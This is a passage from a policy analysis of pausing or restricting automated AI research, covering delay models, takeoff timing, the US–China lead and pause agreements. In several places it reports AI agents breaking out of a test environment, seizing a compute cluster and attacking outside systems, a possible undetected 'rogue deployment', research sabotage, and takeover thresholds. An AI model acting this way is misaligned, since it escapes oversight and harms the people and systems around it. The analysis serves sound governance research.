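| 20% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
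| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting leads to more deaths and improves safety little. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable. The longest delays are justified only when progress is moderate and the initial risk is high.

Changing other assumptions shifts these figures but not the pattern. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting the future at 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay shortens to 6.7 years.

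In a later version of the model, Bostrom separates making AI safer from learning how risky it is. Nobody knows the initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to continue the safety work if it keeps failing. The tests improve the expected outcome only slightly, because Bostrom assumes they are infrequent and not very sensitive.

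Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after people have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for a few months to a few years, before full deployment. This is an argument against restricting automated AI research early, but it depends on the finished system doing little harm until someone decides to deploy it. AI that does AI research is already in use inside the company, and it could become dangerous before anyone makes that decision.

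### When a pause makes things worse

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Compliance paperwork might crowd out real safety work. An exemption for national security might push development into military programmes with less oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends, before people have had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

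Several of these would reduce the protection a pause is supposed to provide, or even increase the expected harm. If a badly made pause raised the expected harm in the running example by 10%, waiting would be worth 80 − 66 − 5 = 9, below the 20 from permitting automation at once.

### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom counts these deaths among the harms of not having superintelligence. If a restriction delays a cure by a year, the people who die during that extra year never benefit from it. Their deaths therefore belong in K, the expected permanent loss from delay, rather than with the benefits that are only postponed. When safety research cuts the harm by 30%, a year's restriction is worth 33 − K, so it stops being worthwhile if K is above 13.

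Only the deaths that the restriction causes belong in K. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach patients around the world. A restriction on automated AI research could also let doctors and drug companies keep using existing models, which would reduce the loss.

Bostrom's basic formula also overstates the number of deaths during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that rate produces an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is about 0.76% (62 million deaths a year among some 8.2 billion people), since most people alive today will die when they are much older. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, a death rate of 2.5% makes it best to launch at once when the risk is below about 19%, while today's actual rate lowers that threshold to about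 6%.

Deaths also count in favor of restriction, because an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. A one-year restriction that lowered that risk by 0.75 percentage points would save about 62 million lives in expectation, as many as die in a year from all causes.

Old and sick people have the most to lose from a delay, while young and healthy people are better able to wait for AI to become safer. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore accept a shorter delay than one that weighs everyone equally.

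### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to future generations, who would never exist if AI caused human extinction. A planner whose priority is human survival should compare the launch risk with the background hazard of extinction, as Binder does, instead of with the death rate. If that hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% each year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4.

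Bostrom is aware of this, and argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. In the 2026 paper, he replies that the whole problem is too complex for a single analysis, so it helps to look at it from one standpoint at a time. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a government that has to choose between 9 years and 38 can't leave out future generations, because their interests are what separates the two options.

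People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans. A grandmother might accept a delay for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that younger people might equally want to hurry for the sake of their parents, and that these preferences roughly cancel out. His reply doesn't cover people who don't want humanity to end, whether or not they have relatives.

### Growth is a weaker reason than health

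Economists have asked how much existential risk faster growth could justify. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that when relative risk aversion is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner should tolerate much more risk, and the tolerable amount rises with faster growth.

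Longer lives would justify accepting much more risk than more goods would. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, that if AI halved mortality, the existential risk people should accept would rise from 4% to 25% or more. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore rests mainly on medicine, and a delay that held back only other kinds of growth would be much easier to justify.

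### Danger from standing still and danger from moving

Binder and Bostrom treat the danger from AI as coming from a single launch, but automated AI research would create danger in two ways. State hazard accumulates over time, because a dangerous model could do harm in any month it is in use. Step hazard comes with each advance, because every stronger model may have properties nobody has seen before. During a pause, step hazard stops accumulating, but existing models still create state hazard.

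Suppose a company will build four more generations of models. Creating each generation adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard, and each month with the latest generation adds 0.005. At three months per generation, the total is 4 × 0.05 + 12 × 0.005 = 0.26. At six months per generation, it is 0.32, because the company creates the same four generations but spends twice as long with dangerous models. A cumulative hazard H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so these totals correspond to about 23% and 27%. Going slower is safer only if safety researchers use the extra year to reduce the total hazard by nearly a fifth.

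Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology and makes people rich enough to spend more on safety. In a 2025 version, they conclude that if risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. They allow for exceptions when policy fails badly or when acceleration is itself dangerous. The second exception could well apply to automated AI research, because such research leaves evaluators less time with each model.

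### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models the takeoff period with both kinds of hazard and safety research. A company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard for every later model. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

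The government in the model wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed about 5% a month for three companies combined, which is close to the monthly risk limit that the AI Futures Project proposed. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead.

The government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is. Without any safety research, the hazard from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity that Gan assumes, each halving takes just under three months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is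 less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no rule can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level.

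At 69% productivity, this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. They get no service for the first 30 months, but computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes later. This measure does not count deaths separately, and some people could die because they lack access to the models during those months. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, a different plan would reduce customers' loss to about 4% and leave the same 8% risk.

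These numbers are based on judgments rather than estimated from data. The year of permitted delay and the length and risk of the takeoff come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgment of how far careful regulation could lower the risk. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rule, that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and that safety knowledge from early models carries over in full to later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost, the 12-month plan would fail even at the assumed productivity.

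When Gan varies these judgments, some conclusions change more than others. With a 36-month takeoff, the two productivity limits fall only from 57% to 50% and from 69% to 59%, but the cost to customers over five years rises from 13% to 43%. The limits stay the same if the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, provided the government tightens the ceiling in proportion.

### What happens to the computing power

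The benefit of a delay depends on what companies do with it. Gan compares several rules that each use up a year's lead. A pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 55 percentage points. A pause that sends all computing power to customers, like the simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project, lowers it by only 12 points.

If safety research achieves nothing, some restrictions make things worse. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research raises the risk by about 5 points, and a 21-month lag on the models that companies may use for research raises it by about 17, because both rules prolong the time spent with dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then gets through the most dangerous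 levels faster. But the pause could raise the risk instead if moving that fast is itself especially dangerous.

Companies can also do more safety research without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking the computing power from customers instead, so that every new model arrives on time. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. For the same loss to customers, the best rule that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

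A government should therefore credit a restriction only with the protection it could not get without delay. Suppose that in the running example, moving computing power from customers to safety could achieve half of the 30% cut in expected harm immediately and at negligible cost. Permitting automation would then be worth 80 − 51 = 29. Waiting a year would still be worth 33, but its advantage would shrink from 13 to 4, so a permanent loss from delay of more than 4 would make permitting automation the better choice.

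## How far uncontrolled acceleration could be undone

The recoverable share, u, has so far been a single number, but acceleration could do lasting harm in several ways, some much easier to reverse than others. New algorithms could spread. Someone could steal or publish a dangerous model. People could lose control of AI systems, or one company or state could become too powerful for anyone to restrain. An economy could also become unable to function without AI systems.

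### Knowledge and copies

Knowledge is the hardest of these to take back, because nobody can make researchers forget a better way of training models. A government can still limit its use. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which inspectors can find, so a government could act fairly quickly against companies on its own territory, though it has no such power abroad. The companies' chips would then sit idle or be redirected. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given model, so these limits become less effective as knowledge accumulates.

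A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a copy from someone else's. The AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against theft by foreign states. Competitors can also gain part of a model's ability without stealing anything, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. A copied model goes out of date and needs chips to run, which limits the harm somewhat. But whoever holds the copy can remove its safeguards or use it to build something better, so nearly all the protection has to be in place before the theft.

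### Control, power and dependence

It is hard to say when an AI takeover would become irreversible, because it would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project distinguishes late thresholds, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, from early ones. The early thresholds include the point at which a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centre, and the point at which the US government can no longer shut down the frontier AI companies. The group prefers the early thresholds, although they are vague and may be harder to agree on, because governments may lose the power to intervene long before a late one. The recoverable share could therefore fall almost to zero before anyone is hurt, in which case a government that judged the danger by the damage so far would badly overestimate what it could still undo.

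Before the early thresholds, people can usually recover fairly easily. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July 2026, they also broke out of a test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. But OpenAI kept enough control to investigate afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. Engineers can correct a fault like that once they know about it. The more capable swarm that Amodei fears might build a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be much harder to reverse, because the computers would belong to many owners, who would have to clean them faster than the swarm could spread.

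METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents which leading AI companies use internally could plausibly have begun a small "rogue deployment", in which they would operate without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a reason to try. Unlike the July incident, which actually happened, this conclusion is about what the agents could have done.

AI systems that do research could also sabotage it, or train the next model to serve their own goals instead of people's. If engineers notice soon, they can go back to an earlier model and lose only the work done since. If they don't, later models may inherit the fault, and the last trustworthy model becomes steadily less useful as a replacement.

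The same process might concentrate power even if humans keep control of the AI. IFP describes a leading company whose internal models become far more capable than those available to the public, which could give the company great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative. Legislatures and courts can regulate such a company or break it up, but only while they can still enforce their decisions, and the process often takes years. If a state holds the power, only its own citizens or other states could take it away.

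Economic dependence is easier to reverse, but reversing it gets harder the longer it lasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. People can relearn such skills and companies can rehire, but an economy reorganised around AI might take years to change back. Dependence is mainly an obstacle to withdrawing a dangerous model already in use. It is much less of an obstacle to a restriction that leaves existing models in service.

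### Recognising the danger and still being too late

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes an 18-month takeoff period at full speed in which the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three months. Progress accelerates for two reasons. The company's growing computing power doubles its research capacity every year, and the models themselves make research ten times as productive by the end as it was at the start. If F is the share of the gain achieved after t months, Gan's equations imply

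F = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

This gives 18% after 9 months, 29% after 12, 49% after 15 and 100% after 18. The path is an illustration, not a forecast, and the tenfold increase is an assumption.

Suppose a government needs six months to put a restriction into effect after recognising a danger. If it recognises the danger in month 12, when the systems have made less than a third of their eventual progress, the restriction takes effect in month 18, when the takeoff is over. To stop the systems about halfway through that progress, the government would have to recognise the danger by month 9.

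This lag reduces r(do), the chance of recognising a danger in time once automation is under way. Suppose that the first clear sign of danger is equally likely to appear at any level of capability, and that people recognise it at once. With a six-month lag, only a sign that appears in the first 12 months comes in time, so r(do) is 0.29.

The lag also reduces u for dangers that people recognise in time. Suppose the share of the harm that a restriction can still avert equals the share of the capability gain still to come. When a sign of danger appears in month 9, a restriction can avert 82% of the harm if the government acts at once, but 51% if it needs six months. If, as Gan assumes, the danger is concentrated in the last three months, a restriction in month 15 could still avert about three quarters of the harm.

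The table uses the simpler assumption for the running example, where permitting automation is worth 20 + 60 × r(do) × u. The product r(do) × u is an average over all the points at which the first sign might appear.

| Time needed to act | Last useful month to recognise the danger | r(do) | r(do) × u | Value of permitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 month | 17 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 44 |
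| 3 months | 15 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 37 |
| 6 months | 12 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 30 |

A government that has already restricted automation doesn't face this lag during the restriction, because it only has to keep its rule in place when bad news comes. The lag therefore lowers r(do) and u but not r(wait), the chance of recognising a danger during the restriction, which strengthens the case for restricting first. Suppose r(wait) is 0.4 and the government could still detect the danger after lifting the restriction. If it can act within a month, a year's restriction is worthwhile when K, the expected permanent loss from delay, is under about 9. If it needs six months, the threshold rises to about 15.

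People also take time to recognise a danger. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report found that the company's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, but the review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the capability gain takes less than 16 weeks. Warning signs appeared at OpenAI weeks before the July attack, according to Axios, but did not prevent it.

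Uncontrolled acceleration may also be getting harder to recognise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A government that used full automation as its warning sign could also miss this earlier acceleration.

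### Evidence of speed

People have observed partial automation and signs of a faster pace at one company, but no takeoff like the one Gan models.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In a standard test, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

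Progress in judgment has been slower. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. The best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement over time is more informative than the percentages themselves, which are inflated by that selection and by the use of another copy of Claude as the judge.

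Outside measurements are mixed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a new technique whose success doesn't show that AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to IFP, Epoch's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR later found a doubling at Anthropic, which points to AI as the main cause today, although Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

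It is less clear how much AI must be helping researchers to produce a doubling. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold rise in code output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that each now gets √8, or 2.83, times as much done (Kwa 2026). But research also needs computing power. Using a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Kwa found that this gain would make research only 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of the gain per researcher is about 2.5 times rather than 2.83, because AI may write code that is needlessly long or of little use.

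Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's doubling and arrived at a much larger figure:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of capability, so to double overall progress they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Testing ideas takes computing power as well as labour, so labour must increase by roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
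3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed today may be about 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The gap between Kwa's estimate and Cotra's also affects what to expect in future. If doubling progress takes ten times the labour, AI is already doing much of the work, but further increases in labour will speed up progress less than Kwa's figures suggest.

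A software-only acceleration would come from better algorithms and more AI labour, without additional chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour would make research 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times would make it 12.6 times as fast. The acceleration could compound, since better models supply more labour. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR measured.

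Kwa estimates that AI companies' computing power triples every year, which by itself multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be about five times as fast.

IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple model from METR projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The company leaders can see unpublished results, but they also have products to sell. The forecasts don't establish how fast progress would be after automation, which matters more for u than the date.

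### Reasons to expect a slower course

Computing power could become the main constraint, because researchers have to test their ideas and even an unlimited supply of AI labour would have to share the same chips. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing and the expansion of electricity grids among the possible limits, and notes that human review could become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It also says that more computing power and data may never produce the judgment of a great researcher.

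IFP also points to a possible shortage of data. Models have improved most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and this ability may not carry over to messier work. In that case, full automation might only keep capability growing at its present rate. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's contribution to the pace of research was in line with current trends.

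None of these limits has yet stopped the acceleration, and METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has started to flatten. But these observations were made while people still did part of the work. As AI makes research labour more plentiful, the shortage of computing power should matter more, so a limit might not appear until later.

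A slower or steadier takeoff would make mistakes easier to correct, though perhaps by less than one might expect. If the takeoff in Gan's formula lasts 36 months instead of 18, the second half of the gain still takes only about four months. For a government that needs six months to act, this longer takeoff raises r(do) × u from 0.16 to 0.23, while steady progress over 18 months raises it to 0.22. Steady progress over 36 months raises it to 0.35, which is still below the 0.40 for a government that can act within a month in the original, fast scenario.

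## The national lead: how long a leader can wait when a rival does not

Opponents of a restriction often warn above all that if the United States slows its AI research and China does not, China may take the lead and keep it. That loss belongs in K, the expected permanent loss from delay. Its size depends on how likely a restriction is to make the United States lose its lead, whether the country could win the lead back, and how much the lead is worth.

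Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, says a freeze on AI development would give China the advantage, and quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, on why the loss would be permanent. A country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could catch up by building more of them. Brose thinks a country that fell behind in AI could not, because better AI builds better AI, so the leader keeps improving faster than its rival.

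By that reasoning, China should be falling further behind. Yet most estimates put it only months behind, largely because it can copy. Brose's account may better fit a later stage, when AI does most of the research.

### What the estimates measure

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Both figures are the group's own judgments. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and after a halt there would be no new American work to copy. Dan Wang gives a lead of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), published by the Hoover Institution.

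Estimates of computing power show a wider gap. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Wang puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1, and the research organisation Forethought puts it at about 9 to 1. These sources may not count the same chips, so the rising figures don't prove the gap is growing.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that "lead" has a clear meaning. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it lasts, and how a small advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. An estimate of the lead in months helps in judging how likely a restriction is to end the US lead, but it doesn't answer any of these questions or show how much the US would lose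 if the lead ended.

### Forethought's case for counting chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and concludes that the answer to the title question is probably yes, because the main US advantage over China is several years of computing power rather than a few months of research.

A steadier pace might lose little time overall, because going too fast has already set OpenAI back by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Slower development would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft. This matters with or without a restriction, since a lead is worth little if a foreign state can steal it overnight.

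According to Parrack, a leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, but does research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed advantage is smaller, close to the square root of 3.5, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips. The US company could therefore match its rival's pace with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

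A country with more chips can also run more AI workers. Suppose the US has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China uses half a unit for research and the US matches it, the US has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This advantage is most useful if the two countries' models are about equally capable, and would be less useful if China's were much better.

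One of Parrack's three objections is that China might pool its computing power while US companies compete. If three US companies shared the nine units equally, each would still have three times as much as all of China, and by the square-root rule would do research about 1.7 times as fast. The objection gets stronger as more companies split the American total, and with nine equal companies, none would have an advantage over China.

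Parrack's case would suffer more if US export controls on chips failed, because it depends entirely on the compute ratio. If the US had only twice as much compute as China, its research would be only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic makes a similar assumption in its two scenarios for 2028, where the US keeps its lead if it tightens the controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling US models, and China catches up if the US does neither.

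The remaining objection is that the US might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. Whether the US could then catch up depends on how strongly better models speed up research.

### Why catching up slows down

Gan models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Each month, copying closes a fixed share of the gap between them. When the leader halts, the follower gains quickly from copying at first, then more slowly as the gap narrows, until it advances only through its own research.

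Let k be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader halts. If both kinds of progress were otherwise steady, and the follower had been keeping pace until then, Gan's formula is

catch-up time ÷ present lag = (1 + k) × ln(1 + k) ÷ k

If the leader pauses, a follower that copies nothing catches up in a time equal to its present lag. A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from copying (k = 4) takes twice as long.

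The formula also works as a check on the AI Futures Project's figures. If China is six months behind and would need a year to catch up, copying must supply about 80% of its progress. That share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. If Chinese companies instead rely mainly on their own research, the formula implies that they would catch up in much less than a year.

Parrack's figures suggest that the safe pause is shorter than twelve months. Gan's main example, which allows research to accelerate, reproduces the twelve-month estimate by assuming that the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. If a US company's extra chips make it 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the counterpart runs at about 53% of its pace. In Gan's calculations, a follower at 42% catches up in 7.6 months and one at 71% in 6.0, so at 53% the safe pause would be closer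 to seven months than to twelve. This assumes that Chinese researchers get as much out of each chip as American ones do, which may overstate the Chinese company's pace.

The US can lengthen this time. In Gan's example, halving the rate of copying lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The AI Futures Project adds that a country that slows down while improving its security could end up with a larger lead at superhuman levels.

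### Slowing down without halting

Most proposals would slow research without stopping it. A leader that slows down keeps its lead indefinitely if its research still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, the leader needs under 1% of its computing power to do this, because the follower's own research is so weak. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, it needs about 14%, if Chinese companies devote as large a share of their chips to research as US companies do at full speed. The AI Futures Project's suggested limit of 5% would then be too low to hold the lead indefinitely, though the US might finish the takeoff period before China overtook it.

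Amodei's proposed waiting period is much milder. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The longer delay roughly equals the lower estimates of the US lead, but the lead would shrink by less than the delay because Chinese companies would also have less to copy.

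A rule that makes one country's AI safer can still make the world more dangerous. Gan compares several rules for the leader, assuming the follower races. The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe under two assumptions. Under the first, when one country completes the takeoff period, the danger from the other country ends too. Under the second, the other country continues and remains dangerous.

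| Rule for the leader | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, chips moved to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, all chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Lag on the models that may do research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

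The risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems, considered alone, from 75% to 65%. But it raises the global danger from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most in the last months of the takeoff period. That gives the follower time to catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous, and the follower's contribution to the global danger rises from 13 percentage points to 47. An early pause avoids this because the follower catches up while the systems are still fairly weak.

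In the summer the AI Futures Project wanted the slowdown to come late, when the risk is highest and AI can help most with safety research. If a rival is racing, Gan's result is a strong objection to that timing. Lifland reports that the group no longer thinks risk ceilings are the right method for now, and prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

In the right-hand column, where the winner can't protect the world from the loser's AI, the risk is at least 86% whatever the leader does alone. Lifland reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. Lifland would pause at once, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China's government seemed determined to race.

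### An agreement that runs out of time

If both countries pause, neither falls behind the other. In Gan's example, a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the global risk to 7%, assuming the first country to finish ends the danger. But each country would do even better by secretly advancing while the other waits.

Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the other 0.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its programme and both fall back to 1.0. Undetected cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over a mutual pause, but discovery lowers its payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. A 32% chance of discovery (0.7/2.2) is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

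Inspectors have to discover cheating before the cheating country catches up. Better monitoring finds cheating sooner but costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. At that maximum, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of detecting cheating.

At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, which is longer than the 6.89 months the inspectors need. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 if it starts after two. From month 18.9, a new secret programme would catch up in less time than the inspectors need, and the agreement fails even though neither country's AI has advanced.

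| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
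| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it and will pay more to monitor it. The figures for computing power suggest that limits on new chips, which aren't among Gan's terms, would help too.

The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. A country that cheated despite a 32% chance of discovery would go undetected about two times in three. The threat to restart also has to be believable. If a race carried the 80% risk in Gan's takeoff scenario, the betrayed country would rather stay paused than join in, and its rival would know it. Cooperation would then be possible only between about month 6 and month 10, after safety research had made a race survivable enough to make the threat believable.

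### When a rival can move first

The value of waiting in the running example assumed that nobody else would act in the meantime. Suppose that a rival may automate its AI research during the year. If it does, it takes the whole benefit when automation is safe, and both countries suffer the harm of 300 when automation is dangerous. With perfect learning, waiting is worth 75 if the rival holds off, but −0.2 × 300 − 5 = −65 if it doesn't. If q is the chance that the rival moves, waiting is worth

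75 − 140 × q

Permitting automation now is worth 20, so the government should wait only if q is below 39%. Anything it learns by waiting is useless once the rival has acted. Economists use the term "pre-emption" for moving early for this reason.

If the rival is certain to move, permitting beats waiting by 85. If the harm rises from 300 to 1,000, permitting is worth −120 and waiting −205, but the difference is still 85 because the greater harm lowers both values by the same amount.

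Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a general model on this cancellation. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner pays a cost I for a system worth V. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each country loses D. The country that comes second gets a share S of the benefit. The two positions are worth

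moving first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

moving second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The term with D is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. A country prefers to move first once V is above I/[(1 − 2S) × π], however large D is. But moving first has a positive expected value only if V is above [I + (1 − π) × D]/[(1 − S) × π]. In the range between these two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each country races even though it expects to lose by racing.

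Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.8, costs 8 to build and leaves nothing for the country that comes second. If each country would lose 300 in a disaster, they race for any prize above 10, even though moving first breaks even only at a prize of 85. If each would lose 1,000, they still race for any prize above 10, but the break-even prize rises to 260. Tan infers that a limited disaster, the "warning shot" that some people expect to make governments more cautious, would not by itself stop the race.

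This result depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that the rival will deploy if the country doesn't, so restraint never prevents the disaster. If holding back could lead to nobody deploying, its value would be zero, which is better than anything in the suicide region.

In Tan's basic model, the system is also equally safe whoever builds it. If a country instead thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, moving first is worth an extra 100 to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the disaster. But if hurrying would make the country's own system the less safe of the two, a larger disaster is a reason to let the rival go first.

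Finally, the winner takes nearly all the benefits. If the two countries would share them equally, neither would gain by being first. In the example with a loss of 1,000, an agreement to give the second country 49% would be enough to stop premature deployment. Tan also considers making the winner post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system, but the deposit would have to be twice each country's loss from the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay.

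### When shared danger sustains restraint

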